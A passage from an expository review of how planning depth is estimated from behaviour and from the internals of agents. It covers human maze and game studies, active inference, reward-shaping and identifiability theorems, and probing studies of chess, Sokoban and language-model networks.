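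Decision times give the planning interpretation some support. In the second experiment, with 100 people and mazes of up to ten rooms, people with a higher γ paused longer before their first move and less before later ones, as if they had planned more in advance. The first pause was about half a second longer at a γ of 1 than at a γ of 0. But the planner whose predictions correlated best with people's choices in that experiment had no discount. Instead, it distorted probabilities, treating large and small rooms as more alike than they were. Kryven and colleagues say their results don't exclude this explanation, so a fitted γ should count as evidence of limited depth only when evidence other than the choices supports it.

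### Gems, rows and moves

The estimates can't go on a single scale, because a step of planning is different in each study.

| Study | One step of depth | Estimated depth | What the fitted planner seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snider and colleagues | a row of disks | about 3 to 5 rows, slow speed | most points |
| Steffen and colleagues | a flight or jump | 2.1 younger, 1.8 older | most fuel |
| van Opheusden and colleagues | a move by either player | 4 to 6 moves | a strong position |
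| Eluchans and colleagues | a gem | 1 to 8 gems, following the problem | shortest path to the next gems |
| Kryven and colleagues | none, since γ is a weight | no count | fewest steps to the exit |

A six-move plan in four-in-a-row includes only three of the player's own moves, while a plan to collect six gems may take a couple of dozen moves across the grid. Converting everything into seconds would help only a little. Four rows in Snider and colleagues' task took about four seconds, but a board game has no fixed pace. A player who thinks for a minute before each move hasn't planned further than one who thinks for ten seconds and foresees the same line of play.

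Estimates of planning depth can differ widely even for the same game. According to Eluchans and colleagues' review of earlier work, classical studies of top chess players found average depths between 3.6 and 5.4 moves, while another study reported 13.8 for grandmasters. The gap could reflect differences in the players, the positions or the method of counting.

If people do adapt their depth, a single task can give at most a lower bound on how far they can plan. Someone who plans two gems ahead because two are enough may be able to plan eight ahead. Steffen and colleagues found that mean depth rose by about 0.7 when people had three actions instead of two. Some of this rise came from the model, which allowed a depth of three only when there were three actions. If every permitted depth had been equally common, the mean would still have risen from 1.5 to 2. But most people averaged less than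 two in the shorter rounds and two or more in the longer ones, which suggests they hadn't reached their limit in the shorter rounds.

Depth may also change within a task. Ott, Marković and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, had 89 people collect two kinds of points over rounds of 15 trials. Reaching ten points of one kind earned five cents, and reaching ten of each earned ten cents. Early in a round, 42% of choices differed from an optimal planner's, and people seemed to rely on a general preference for pursuing one goal or both. Near the end they planned ahead and chose almost optimally, so an average depth for the whole round would not accurately describe either phase.

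### No fit of an active inference model

None of these studies fits an active inference model to people's choices. Steffen and colleagues and Ott and colleagues both use planners from reinforcement learning, which maximise expected reward. The board-game model comes from heuristic search in artificial intelligence. The other planners search for the most points, the shortest path or the quickest way out. Marković and Kiebel, who co-wrote the spaceship study, have also simulated active inference agents that adjust their own curiosity, but the planners in the spaceship study maximise only fuel.

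A search of PubMed, the main biomedical research database, found no study that estimates the depth of an active inference agent's policies from behaviour, though such work may exist elsewhere. In principle the procedure would be the same, except that expected free energy would replace expected reward and the agent's preferences would also need to be estimated.

The estimated depth could depend on the theory used to fit the choices. A researcher who fitted reward-seeking planners to the curious one-step agent in the cheese-and-shock maze would estimate its depth as two, because a planner that seeks only cheese would visit the cue only if it looked two steps ahead. The published methods may therefore overestimate how far people plan when they are curious. The error should be small when everything relevant is visible, as in four-in-a-row or the gem problems, because there is little left to find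 out.

Curiosity could play a larger part in the maze searches, and Kryven and colleagues tested a rule that resembles a curious agent with a planning depth of one. It weighs the distance to a room against the number of hidden tiles the room would reveal, without considering what comes after. In the first experiment, the best version of this rule did slightly worse than the discounting planner. For the second, they designed mazes in which each available first move led to a room of the same size at the same distance, so the rule rated them equally. People's choices still followed the predictions of the planners, which took into account the rooms reachable afterwards. One-step curiosity of this kind therefore doesn't explain the results, but the experiment didn't include an agent that was curious and also planned several steps ahead.

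## Why the same choices can come from different depths

At the fork, an agent that plans four steps ahead takes path B with probability 0.881, because path B brings an outcome worth 3 at step 4 and path A brings only an outcome worth 1 at step 1. An agent that plans one step ahead takes path B with the same probability if it has the same precision and log-preferences of 3 for the entrance of path B and 1 for the entrance of path A, because the difference between the paths is again 2.

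More data from the same fork won't show which explanation is right. If a woman takes B eight times out of ten, her choices have a likelihood of 0.0051 under either explanation, and the two likelihoods would still be equal after a million visits. Researchers who estimate people's planning depth avoid this problem by assuming they know what people want, such as fuel or points. An observer who has to infer both the wants and the depth can always assume a different depth and adjust the wants to fit the same choices.

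Everyday behaviour has the same ambiguity. A man who puts his bins out every Monday evening may be thinking of Tuesday's collection and the smell if he misses it. Or he may just dislike seeing a full bin by the back door and never think about Tuesday.

### Moving the value to the front of the path

The trick with the entrances works far beyond the fork. In reinforcement learning, where rewards do the job of log-preferences, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to an agent's rewards leave its best course of action the same. They showed that a designer can add a reward for each move of the form

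F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the move, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With no discounting, the additions along a path sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Every path from the same start to an end with zero potential therefore gains or loses the same total, so an agent that looks all the way to the end ranks the paths as it would without the additions.

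An agent that looks less far ahead may rank them differently, but it will still choose as well as one that looks further if the potential is the optimal value function. This function gives the largest total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards. In the fork example, it is 3 at the start and along path B until the outcome arrives, and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | A, original | A, shaped | B, original | B, shaped |
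|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

Both totals fall by 3, so path B is still better by 2. But the whole difference now appears at step 1, so an agent with the shaped rewards takes B with probability 0.881 whether it plans one, four or forty steps ahead. Its values for the two paths are −2 and 0, while the agent that liked the entrances had values of 1 and 3, but the difference is 2 for both agents.

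A lecture at Brown University (2024) describes the same effect on value iteration, a planning method that normally needs many passes to carry the value of distant rewards back to the present. With the optimal value function as the potential, it finishes after one pass. Designers rarely have the exact function, and according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, Ng and colleagues recommend approximating it. An agent with a rough approximation still has to search, but only far enough to correct the errors. The preferences of the simulated rat that crossed a maze by looking four moves ahead were such an approximation, since they rose towards the target eight moves away.

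Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is sure to preserve an agent's best choices in every environment. If a designer rewards an agent for each step towards an exit but doesn't penalise steps away from it, the agent may collect the most reward by pacing back and forth. So an observer can't explain a far-sighted agent's choices with just any set of nearby wants. But a suitable set always exists, so the choices alone can't establish the agent's depth.

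A designer, natural selection or the agent's own past learning has to compute the potential. But like the heating timer, the agent needs no foresight of its own when it acts. The agent that likes path B's entrance has a horizon of concern of one step, even if someone chose its preferences because of what happens at step 4.

The stored values need not be preferences either. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, compares a learner that receives the extra rewards with one that instead starts with matching estimates of how good each action is. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad category of policies they behave indistinguishably. An agent that heads for the entrance of path B may therefore want to be there, or it may only expect good things to follow from going there, and that expectation may be just a stored number.

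### Intermediate goals in active inference

Active inference modellers face the same choice when they define an agent's preferences. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared agents whose only goal was a final destination with agents that also had an intermediate goal for each step on the way. They call the second arrangement goal shaping and liken it to reward shaping. They also varied whether goals were hard or soft. A hard goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one location, while a soft goal gives some to nearby locations.

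The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They knew where they were but had to learn what each action did. Every agent planned four steps ahead, comparing up to 256 action sequences, six of which reached the goal. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

With hard intermediate goals, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft intermediate goals, they took until about the seventeenth episode and still failed occasionally. Agents without intermediate goals learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50. After that, at least 60% of them succeeded in most episodes.

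All the agents planned four steps ahead, though an observer might easily think that those with intermediate goals planned further. The difference came partly from an odd property of risk, which can be lower for an unfamiliar route than for one the agent knows will reach the goal. Suppose an agent's preferences put 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares. A familiar route spends three steps on other squares, at a risk of 4.61 each, and then reaches the goal at a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an unfamiliar route leads, it predicts all nine squares equally at every step, and the risk is only 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total.

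An intermediate goal for each step removes this problem. If the preferences put 0.92 on the right square at every step, the familiar route has a total risk of 0.33. In the experiment, agents without intermediate goals did sometimes assign more probability to failing routes than to successful ones. They often reached the corner anyway, because they chose each action after adding up the probabilities of all the routes that began with it.

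The comparison with reward shaping is useful but not exact. Potential-based shaping would have kept the six successful routes equally good, but the intermediate goals singled out one of them, and the agents stuck to it. Agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six and learned more about what their actions did.

### Searching backwards from the goal

An agent can also work out useful intermediate steps for itself. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called inductive planning, in which the agent searches backwards from a goal before it searches forwards from the present.

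The agent begins with a list that contains only the goal state. In each round, it adds every state from which some action could lead to a state already on the list, and it stops when its own present state joins the list. If this takes 12 rounds, the goal is 12 steps away. Any action that leads to a state that was not on the list after 11 rounds would leave the agent unable to reach the goal in the remaining 11 steps, so the agent adds a large penalty to that action's expected free energy. It then chooses by expected free energy as usual, and repeats the procedure at the next step.

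The backward search takes little compute because the agent checks only whether each transition's probability exceeds a small threshold, which turns the calculation into a series of true-or-false operations. It also saves compute by not listing the possible paths.

At the fork, the list extends backwards from the outcome at step 4 along path B to the start, and never includes path A. If the penalty for leaving the list is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, an agent that looks one step ahead scores path A at 1 − 6.9 = −5.9 and path B at 0, so it takes B with probability 0.997.

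Friston and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was a version of Pong, modelled on an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish controlled the paddle and received unpredictable stimulation whenever they missed the ball. A simulated agent with no preference for hitting the ball learned to avoid misses because it couldn't predict what it would observe after one. In a box five units wide and six high, it managed rallies of up to seven hits. In a wider, lower box, where it had to start moving the paddle earlier, its rallies were no longer than four hits. When the researchers made hitting the ball its goal and let it search backwards, it played fluently in the harder box after about three minutes of simulated time.

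In the second task, an agent explored a maze for 256 steps and then had to reach a target without stepping on forbidden squares. It took a shortcut across one when its preference against those squares was weak. With a strong preference, it took a permitted route of about 20 steps, using a backward search that could extend to 32 steps.

The third task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves balls between three towers to reach a target arrangement. The researchers set 100 problems using four balls, which have 360 possible arrangements. Both agents looked only one move ahead. The agent without the backward search solved problems of up to four moves, while the agent with it solved all 100, including some that took eight moves or more.

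The first agent solved four-move problems while planning only one move ahead. Friston and colleagues explain that some arrangements look more like the target than others, and the agent found those less surprising. Resemblance to the target thus gave the agent a rough guide to how close it was to a solution, which was reliable enough for four-move problems but not for five-move ones. An observer who saw only the agent's success could have wrongly inferred a planning depth of four.

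### Which number is the horizon?

When the successful puzzle-solver starts eight moves from its target, it looks one move forwards and can search backwards over as many as 64 moves. Describing its planning depth as one is accurate but misleading, because its first move depends on where it wants to be eight moves later.

The horizon of concern is more informative here. If someone changes the target arrangement, the agent works out a new list and may make a different first move. Its goal eight moves ahead therefore affects its present choice, so its horizon of concern on that problem is eight moves. The figure of 64 is only an upper limit on how distant a goal it could pursue. A modeller should report all three numbers and say which one measures the forward search.

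On this measure, the puzzle-solver differs from the agent that likes the entrance of path B, even though both look one step forwards. The puzzle-solver works out each time which moves serve its goal, whereas the other agent has stored the answer. If someone saved the results of the backward search and deleted the search procedure, the puzzle-solver would keep making the same moves towards the same target, but its horizon of concern would shrink to one step.

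In a later version of the method, described in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025), the agent recomputes the shortest route to the nearest goal at every step, after removing any transitions to states it has found undesirable. Both versions need precise beliefs about which state the agent is in and which transitions are possible, so they suit puzzles and small arcade games better than situations in which almost anything could happen next. The basic method also can't weigh a likely route against an unlikely one once both pass the threshold, because its list records only whether a state can reach the goal.

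Friston and colleagues also suggest from the Pong results that the neurons in the dish planned with a model of consequences but without a goal, since the neurons never played as fluently as the agent that searched backwards from a goal. They call behaviour planned without a goal "sentient" and behaviour planned towards one "intentional". Short rallies are weak evidence that the neurons had no goal, because neurons with a goal might also have produced them if they learned slowly or controlled the paddle poorly.

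### A description that fits every depth

Active inference could settle which explanation is right if every agent had only one correct active inference description, because that description would include the agent's horizon. Da Costa and colleagues prove that at least one such description exists for any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions. The agent behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some model of what its actions lead to and some set of preferences.

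The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the agent and its environment evolve together as a random process. Second, the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment's path determines what the agent observes and does. Third, the possible paths are countable, as they are when time passes in steps and there are finitely many states.

The proof depends on defining an agent's preferences as the probabilities of what will happen to it and its surroundings, given its history but not its next action. An agent that usually ends up somewhere therefore counts as preferring to be there. With this definition, the expected free energy of a course of action equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it.

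An observer who records only which entrance the agent uses at the fork will find preferences of 0.881 for B's and 0.119 for A's. The expected free energy is then −ln 0.881 = 0.13 for path B and −ln 0.119 = 2.13 for path A. An observer who records all four steps finds the same two probabilities for the whole paths, and so gets the same expected free energies. Recording forty steps wouldn't change them either. The theorem gives a correct active inference description of the agent at each of these horizons, so we can't use it to determine which horizon the agent uses.

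Da Costa and colleagues give an example in which changing what an agent wants has the same effect on its behaviour as changing how it chooses. In their T-maze, a cautious active inference agent looks at the cue before choosing an arm, while an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to prefer this to gambling. If the modeller charges the second agent $1 for staying in the middle and raises the loss in the bad arm from $1,000 to $1,001, gambling is worth $999.50 on average and looking at the cue is worth $1,000. The reward maximiser then behaves like the cautious agent. A loss of $1,005 would produce the same behaviour, so an observer could not tell from the agent's choices in that maze which figure the modeller had used.

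### What choices can pin down

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Theorists have worked out how much ambiguity about those rewards remains even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cover agents that weight future rewards in any way. Their framework includes what they call bounded planning, in which an agent counts rewards in full up to some step and ignores all later ones.

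The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, an environment in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and an agent that chooses by a softmax. The observer knows the agent's exact choice probabilities, how the environment works, and how the agent weights the future. Even with this much information, the observer can determine the rewards from the agent's choices only up to a generalised form of potential shaping. The paper proves this for two of the three types of agent it studies and leaves the exact ambiguity for the third type open.

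A further theorem concerns predictions about an agent with a different horizon. If two agents give different weights to the next step relative to the present one, then in nearly any such environment, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same choices in the first agent but different choices in the second. The theorem applies to a one-step planner and a four-step planner, because the first gives the next step a weight of zero and the second gives it a weight of one. Planners with depths of two and four weight the next step equally, and for them Skalse and Abate's results guarantee such counterparts only in some environments.

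For example, one agent at the fork likes the entrance of path B. We can infer from its choices that it values that entrance higher than the other by 2, but not how it would value the outcome at step 4. That value might be 3 or −10. If someone extended this agent's planning to four steps, it would take path B with a probability of 0.993 in the first case and 0.0003 in the second.

These theorems assume that the observer knows the horizon, and identifying rewards is harder without that knowledge. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning both an agent's rewards and its way of choosing from a single stream of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that looks for the simplest combined explanation will always have degenerate solutions available.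 For example, an agent that simply wants to do whatever it does would fit any record. Assuming a horizon doesn't remove the difficulty, because a wrong assumption about how people choose can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues that found such errors, which shrank as the assumptions improved.

Even an observer who knows the agent's rewards may not be able to infer its depth from seeing it in only one situation. Skalse and Abate illustrate their types of agent with someone who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefit (30). She gives the next step a weight of 1, the one after it 1/2 and the third 1/3, so at the start the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once she has the membership, exercising is the next step, so continuing is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and she would rather go home. If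 she foresees this change of mind, she never buys the membership.

A planner who counts only the present step and the next one also refuses the membership, because she sees the fee and the exercise but not the benefit. The two women have the same rewards and make the same choice, although one looks three steps ahead and the other looks two. They would choose differently if each had a free membership. The three-step planner would go home, while the two-step planner would now see the benefit, value the exercise at −16 + 30 = 14, and go to the gym.

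An observer who can vary the rewards in known amounts can do better still. At the fork, suppose path A's outcome is worth u, path B's is worth v, the agent gives step 4 a weight of w, and its precision is γ. The log odds of choosing B are then

ln[P(B) / P(A)] = γ(wv − u)

Raising u by 1 lowers the log odds by γ, and raising v by 1 raises them by γw, so the ratio of the two effects gives w. Repeating this with path B's outcome at other steps gives a weight for each delay. An agent with a firm cut-off after step 4 has weights of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the first six steps. An agent that discounts by 0.8 has weights of 1, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33. This method assumes that the observer can measure both outcomes in the same units, and that changing one doesn't affect anything else the agent wants. The second assumption fails if the agent also cares about the entrances for their own sake.

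### Changing what lies ahead

The simplest way to tell the two agents at the fork apart is to change the outcome at step 4, let them know about the change, and watch what they do before they can learn from new experience. The table shows the probability that each agent takes path B. It includes a third agent, which looks one step forwards, searches backwards, and treats the outcome as its goal if the outcome is worth more than zero.

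| Value of the outcome at step 4 | Plans four steps | Likes B's entrance | Searches backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.997 |
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| −3 | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.269 |

When the outcome becomes worthless, the four-step planner mostly switches to path A, while the agent that likes the entrance continues as before. The woman's earlier choices, B eight times out of ten, gave no evidence either way. Suppose she now takes B only twice out of ten. Assuming her precision hasn't changed, these choices are nearly 190,000 times more probable if she plans four steps ahead than if she just likes the entrance.

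Intermediate values of the outcome distinguish the planner from the agent that searches backwards, because the planner's choices change gradually with the value while the other agent's change only when the outcome stops being a goal. The two also respond differently to a harmful outcome, because without a goal the backward searcher can't anticipate anything beyond the first step.

Cancelling this week's collection could be a similar test for the man with the bins. He will leave them where they are if he was thinking of Tuesday's collection, and put them out anyway if he only dislikes the sight of them.

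The timing of the test matters, because an agent that has walked down path B and found nothing there may learn to dislike the entrance. After a few such visits, the one-step agent will also prefer path A. Some agents could revise their stored values without revisiting the path, by replaying old experiences with the news taken into account. A change in behaviour would then show that the distant outcome can influence the choice, but not that the agent searches four steps ahead when it chooses. An agent that doesn't change its behaviour may have failed to understand the news, or may not believe it.

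Blocking path B at step 3 tests whether the agent uses its knowledge of the route. The four-step planner sees that B no longer leads to the outcome and mostly takes path A, while the agent that likes the entrance still goes in. But agents with the same planning depth may respond differently if one knows more routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that their agents without intermediate goals might cope better with an obstacle because they had explored more of the grid, but they didn't test this by blocking a path. If they are right, an observer who took failure at a blocked path as a sign of short-sightedness would misjudge agents that had learned only one route.

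Observing an agent in several environments also helps, because the potential that makes a short-sighted agent look far-sighted depends on which states lead to which. Suppose path B's outcome moves from step 4 to step 6. It is now beyond the four-step planner's horizon, so that planner takes B with probability 0.269, while the agent that likes the entrance still takes B with probability 0.881. The longer paper by Skalse and Abate cites a proof by Cao and colleagues that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Like most such results, the proof concerns rewards rather than horizons, and the observer has to assume that the agent wants the same things in every environment.

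An agent that recognises each environment could still store a separate set of entrance preferences for every one it has met. This becomes less plausible as the number of environments grows. With 20 junctions that can each be open or closed, there are 1,048,576 possible mazes. An agent that chooses well in mazes it has never seen is unlikely to have stored an answer for each.

Observers can also record how long an agent takes to choose and what it looks at before choosing. Response times and eye movements have supported some estimates of human planning depth. Other things being equal, an agent that searches more branches should take longer, while one that looks up a stored preference should take about the same time at every fork. But a quick choice is poor evidence of a short horizon, because the backward search in the Tower of Hanoi covered 64 moves within milliseconds, and a person may have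 planned before the timing began.

What an agent checks before choosing can reveal more about its depth than the choice itself. Suppose the outcome at step 4 is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0, and the agent can check which before it chooses. For simplicity, assume it always takes the better option. Without checking, a four-step planner expects 1.5 from path B. Checking raises its average to 2, because it can take B when the outcome is worth 3 and A otherwise. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.5 for the information, while an agent that cares only about the entrances should give up nothing.

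This test could mistake a curious agent for a planner. To tell them apart, the observer can raise the value of path A's outcome from 1 to 5. Nothing the agent could learn about step 4 would then make path B the better choice, so a planner that cares only about outcomes would stop checking. A curious agent would keep checking, and the observer would have to subtract the checking due to curiosity before treating the rest as evidence of a long horizon.

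## Looking for look-ahead inside trained networks

If the agent at the fork is an artificial neural network, researchers can study how it computes its choice as well as which choice it makes. The network turns its input into a choice through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called its activity. Researchers can record these numbers or overwrite them while the network is still computing its choice.

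### Reading a plan and rewriting it

The search for a plan usually has two steps. Researchers first train a probe, typically a very simple classifier, to predict a move or state some steps ahead from the network's present activity, and test it on new cases. They then alter that activity to represent a different future and check whether the network's present choice changes as it would if the network were planning.

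Decoding a future outcome from a network's activity isn't enough to show that the network planned that far ahead. Suppose a network has a planning depth of one and takes path B only because it prefers the entrance. Its activity encodes that it is about to enter path B, and path B always leads to the outcome at step 4. A probe could therefore learn to predict that outcome perfectly, even though the network doesn't look beyond the first step. Researchers could detect this by overwriting whatever the activity encodes about step 4 with "nothing there". A four-step planner would then mostly switch to path A, while this network would still enter path B.

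A powerful enough probe could also work out a good chess move itself from network activity that only records the position, since the position contains all the information needed to find one. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by training the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network for comparison.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, found a subtler problem when looking for signs that a language model represents the route it doesn't take. A probe that recognised the chosen route could identify the other by elimination. In matched cases that ruled this out, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A better probe might still find the other route, so Sion doesn't conclude that the model ignores it.

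### A chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both steps to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a network with a search through possible moves, but the researchers studied the network without the search. The network processes the board once to propose a move, and has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

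They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead to this checkmate, its choice of the first move should depend on what it has computed about h4, where the third move lands.

A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network. For the intervention, the researchers altered a detail of the board that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the altered board, copied its activity at a single square, and pasted it into a run on the original board.

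Pasting in the activity of the third move's square at the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the squares of the first move and the alteration, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce the probability from 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found part of the route the information takes. One component of the twelfth layer has 4,096 connections between squares, and one of these often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

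This is strong evidence that Leela looks three moves ahead in these puzzles, counting both players' moves. But the researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives, and planning depth requires that comparison.

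Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly between positions. Giving Leela a single planning depth would therefore be misleading. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned habits can override the network's look-ahead. An observer might then decode a good plan from the network even though it plays a different move.

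### A box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate model of the effects of its actions.

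The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square of the eight-by-eight board, whether the agent would step onto it again and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when they used the agent's activity than when they used the raw board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

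These routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. The backward growth resembles the inductive planning of Friston and colleagues, although nobody programmed it here. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one, which suggests that it evaluates alternatives. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded routes became better predictions of its later actions.

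To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long path to the same goal, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short path and the pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long path, then counted how often the agent solved the level by taking the long path. They repeated this with patterns from random probes.

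| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's walk, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's walk, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between probes, so the box result in layer 3 is the clearest. Because the researchers marked only the first square of the longer route, the agent had to work out the rest. But they renewed the "never" marks at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would have kept to the new plan without them.

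This agent's planning depth is hard to quantify. The probes predict whether the agent will ever use a square again, but not when. Some decoded plans extend to the solution of the level, which could be a few moves away or dozens.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It could plan a line's rhyme before writing the line, or write most of the line and then look for a word that rhymes.

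In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, "rabbit" was already active in the model at the break between the two lines, seven words before the model wrote it. When the researchers altered this activity, the model changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

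Anthropic summarises the result by saying that Claude plans "many words ahead". The study shows that this can happen, but not how common it is, because it was a qualitative study of one model.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned the finding into a definition with two conditions. The model must contain a representation of a future word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that fit the future one (backward planning). The second condition matters more for measuring a horizon because it requires the future word to affect the present choice.

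One study tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". If it is going to write "accountant", it should first write "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually got "an" right. Suppressing the largest model's internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so it does look ahead in this task, but only one word past the one it is writing.

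The models showed much less foresight in rhyming couplets. The researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas it rhymed successfully about 60% of the time without interference. But the words before the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models mostly wrote the second line with little planning and looked back for the rhyme when the line was nearly over.

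*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows most clearly why decoding needs to be paired with an intervention. The study covered 14 open models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the activity at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word, about eight tokens ahead, much better than a probe on the first token of the new line.

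They then gave each model a first line ending in "fright" and replaced its activity at the line break with activity from the same line ending in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, such replacements produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model they had almost no effect, though replacing the activity at the rhyme word usually worked. Those models evidently drew on the first line's rhyme word when producing the rhyme, and did not use what the probe had found at the line break.

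The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of lines, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also counted only final rhymes. Gemma therefore meets Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, but it is unclear whether it meets the second.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler intervention of this kind. They changed models' rhymes and answers to questions by adding a fixed pattern to the models' activity.

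### Planning in longer reasoning

Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from each point in the chain, what the model would write next and what its final answer would be. They used 12 kinds of task and concluded that the models are "myopic".

In one task, the model had to determine whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. When the model had one digit left to count, the probe predicted the answer with 51% accuracy, no better than a coin toss. Once the model had counted the last digit, accuracy rose to 97%. When the probe predicted upcoming tokens, its top five guesses included the right one more than half the time only up to two tokens ahead, except in tasks with very regular solutions.

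These results show that the models haven't computed their answers in advance, but they could still have a plan. Someone counting red cars in a car park can plan to walk along every row without knowing whether the total will be odd. Probes for the final answer would miss that kind of plan. Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the length of the whole chain and mostly couldn't, which is better evidence against a detailed plan, though they made no interventions.

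The depth also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) trained small models on several tasks and measured how much information their processing of the prompt shared with their later decisions. When the models continued sentences in an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. When they had to find a path through a network of points, it stayed high for later points on the path. On short paths, the models' activity also shared about six to eight times as much information with a correct path they didn't take as with a wrong one. This suggests that they had more than one option available, but we can't tell whether they compared the options without an intervention.

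The evidence so far suggests that language models sometimes plan a word or a rhyme ahead, but it doesn't support a general figure for how far ahead they plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so the largest commercial models may plan further ahead. Size can't be the only factor, though, because Ma and Rui found no effect at the line break in a model with 70 billion parameters but a clear one in a model with 27 billion.

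### Hours of work are not hours of foresight

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a much larger number for language models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this horizon at around 110 minutes for the best models of the time and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. An agent can complete a long task by making a short plan, seeing what happens and planning again, as the simulated rat did when it crossed an eight-move maze by looking four moves ahead, so these results don't show that the models planned 110 minutes ahead. The models may also need far less time than a person to do the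 same task.

### Plans without a table of preferences

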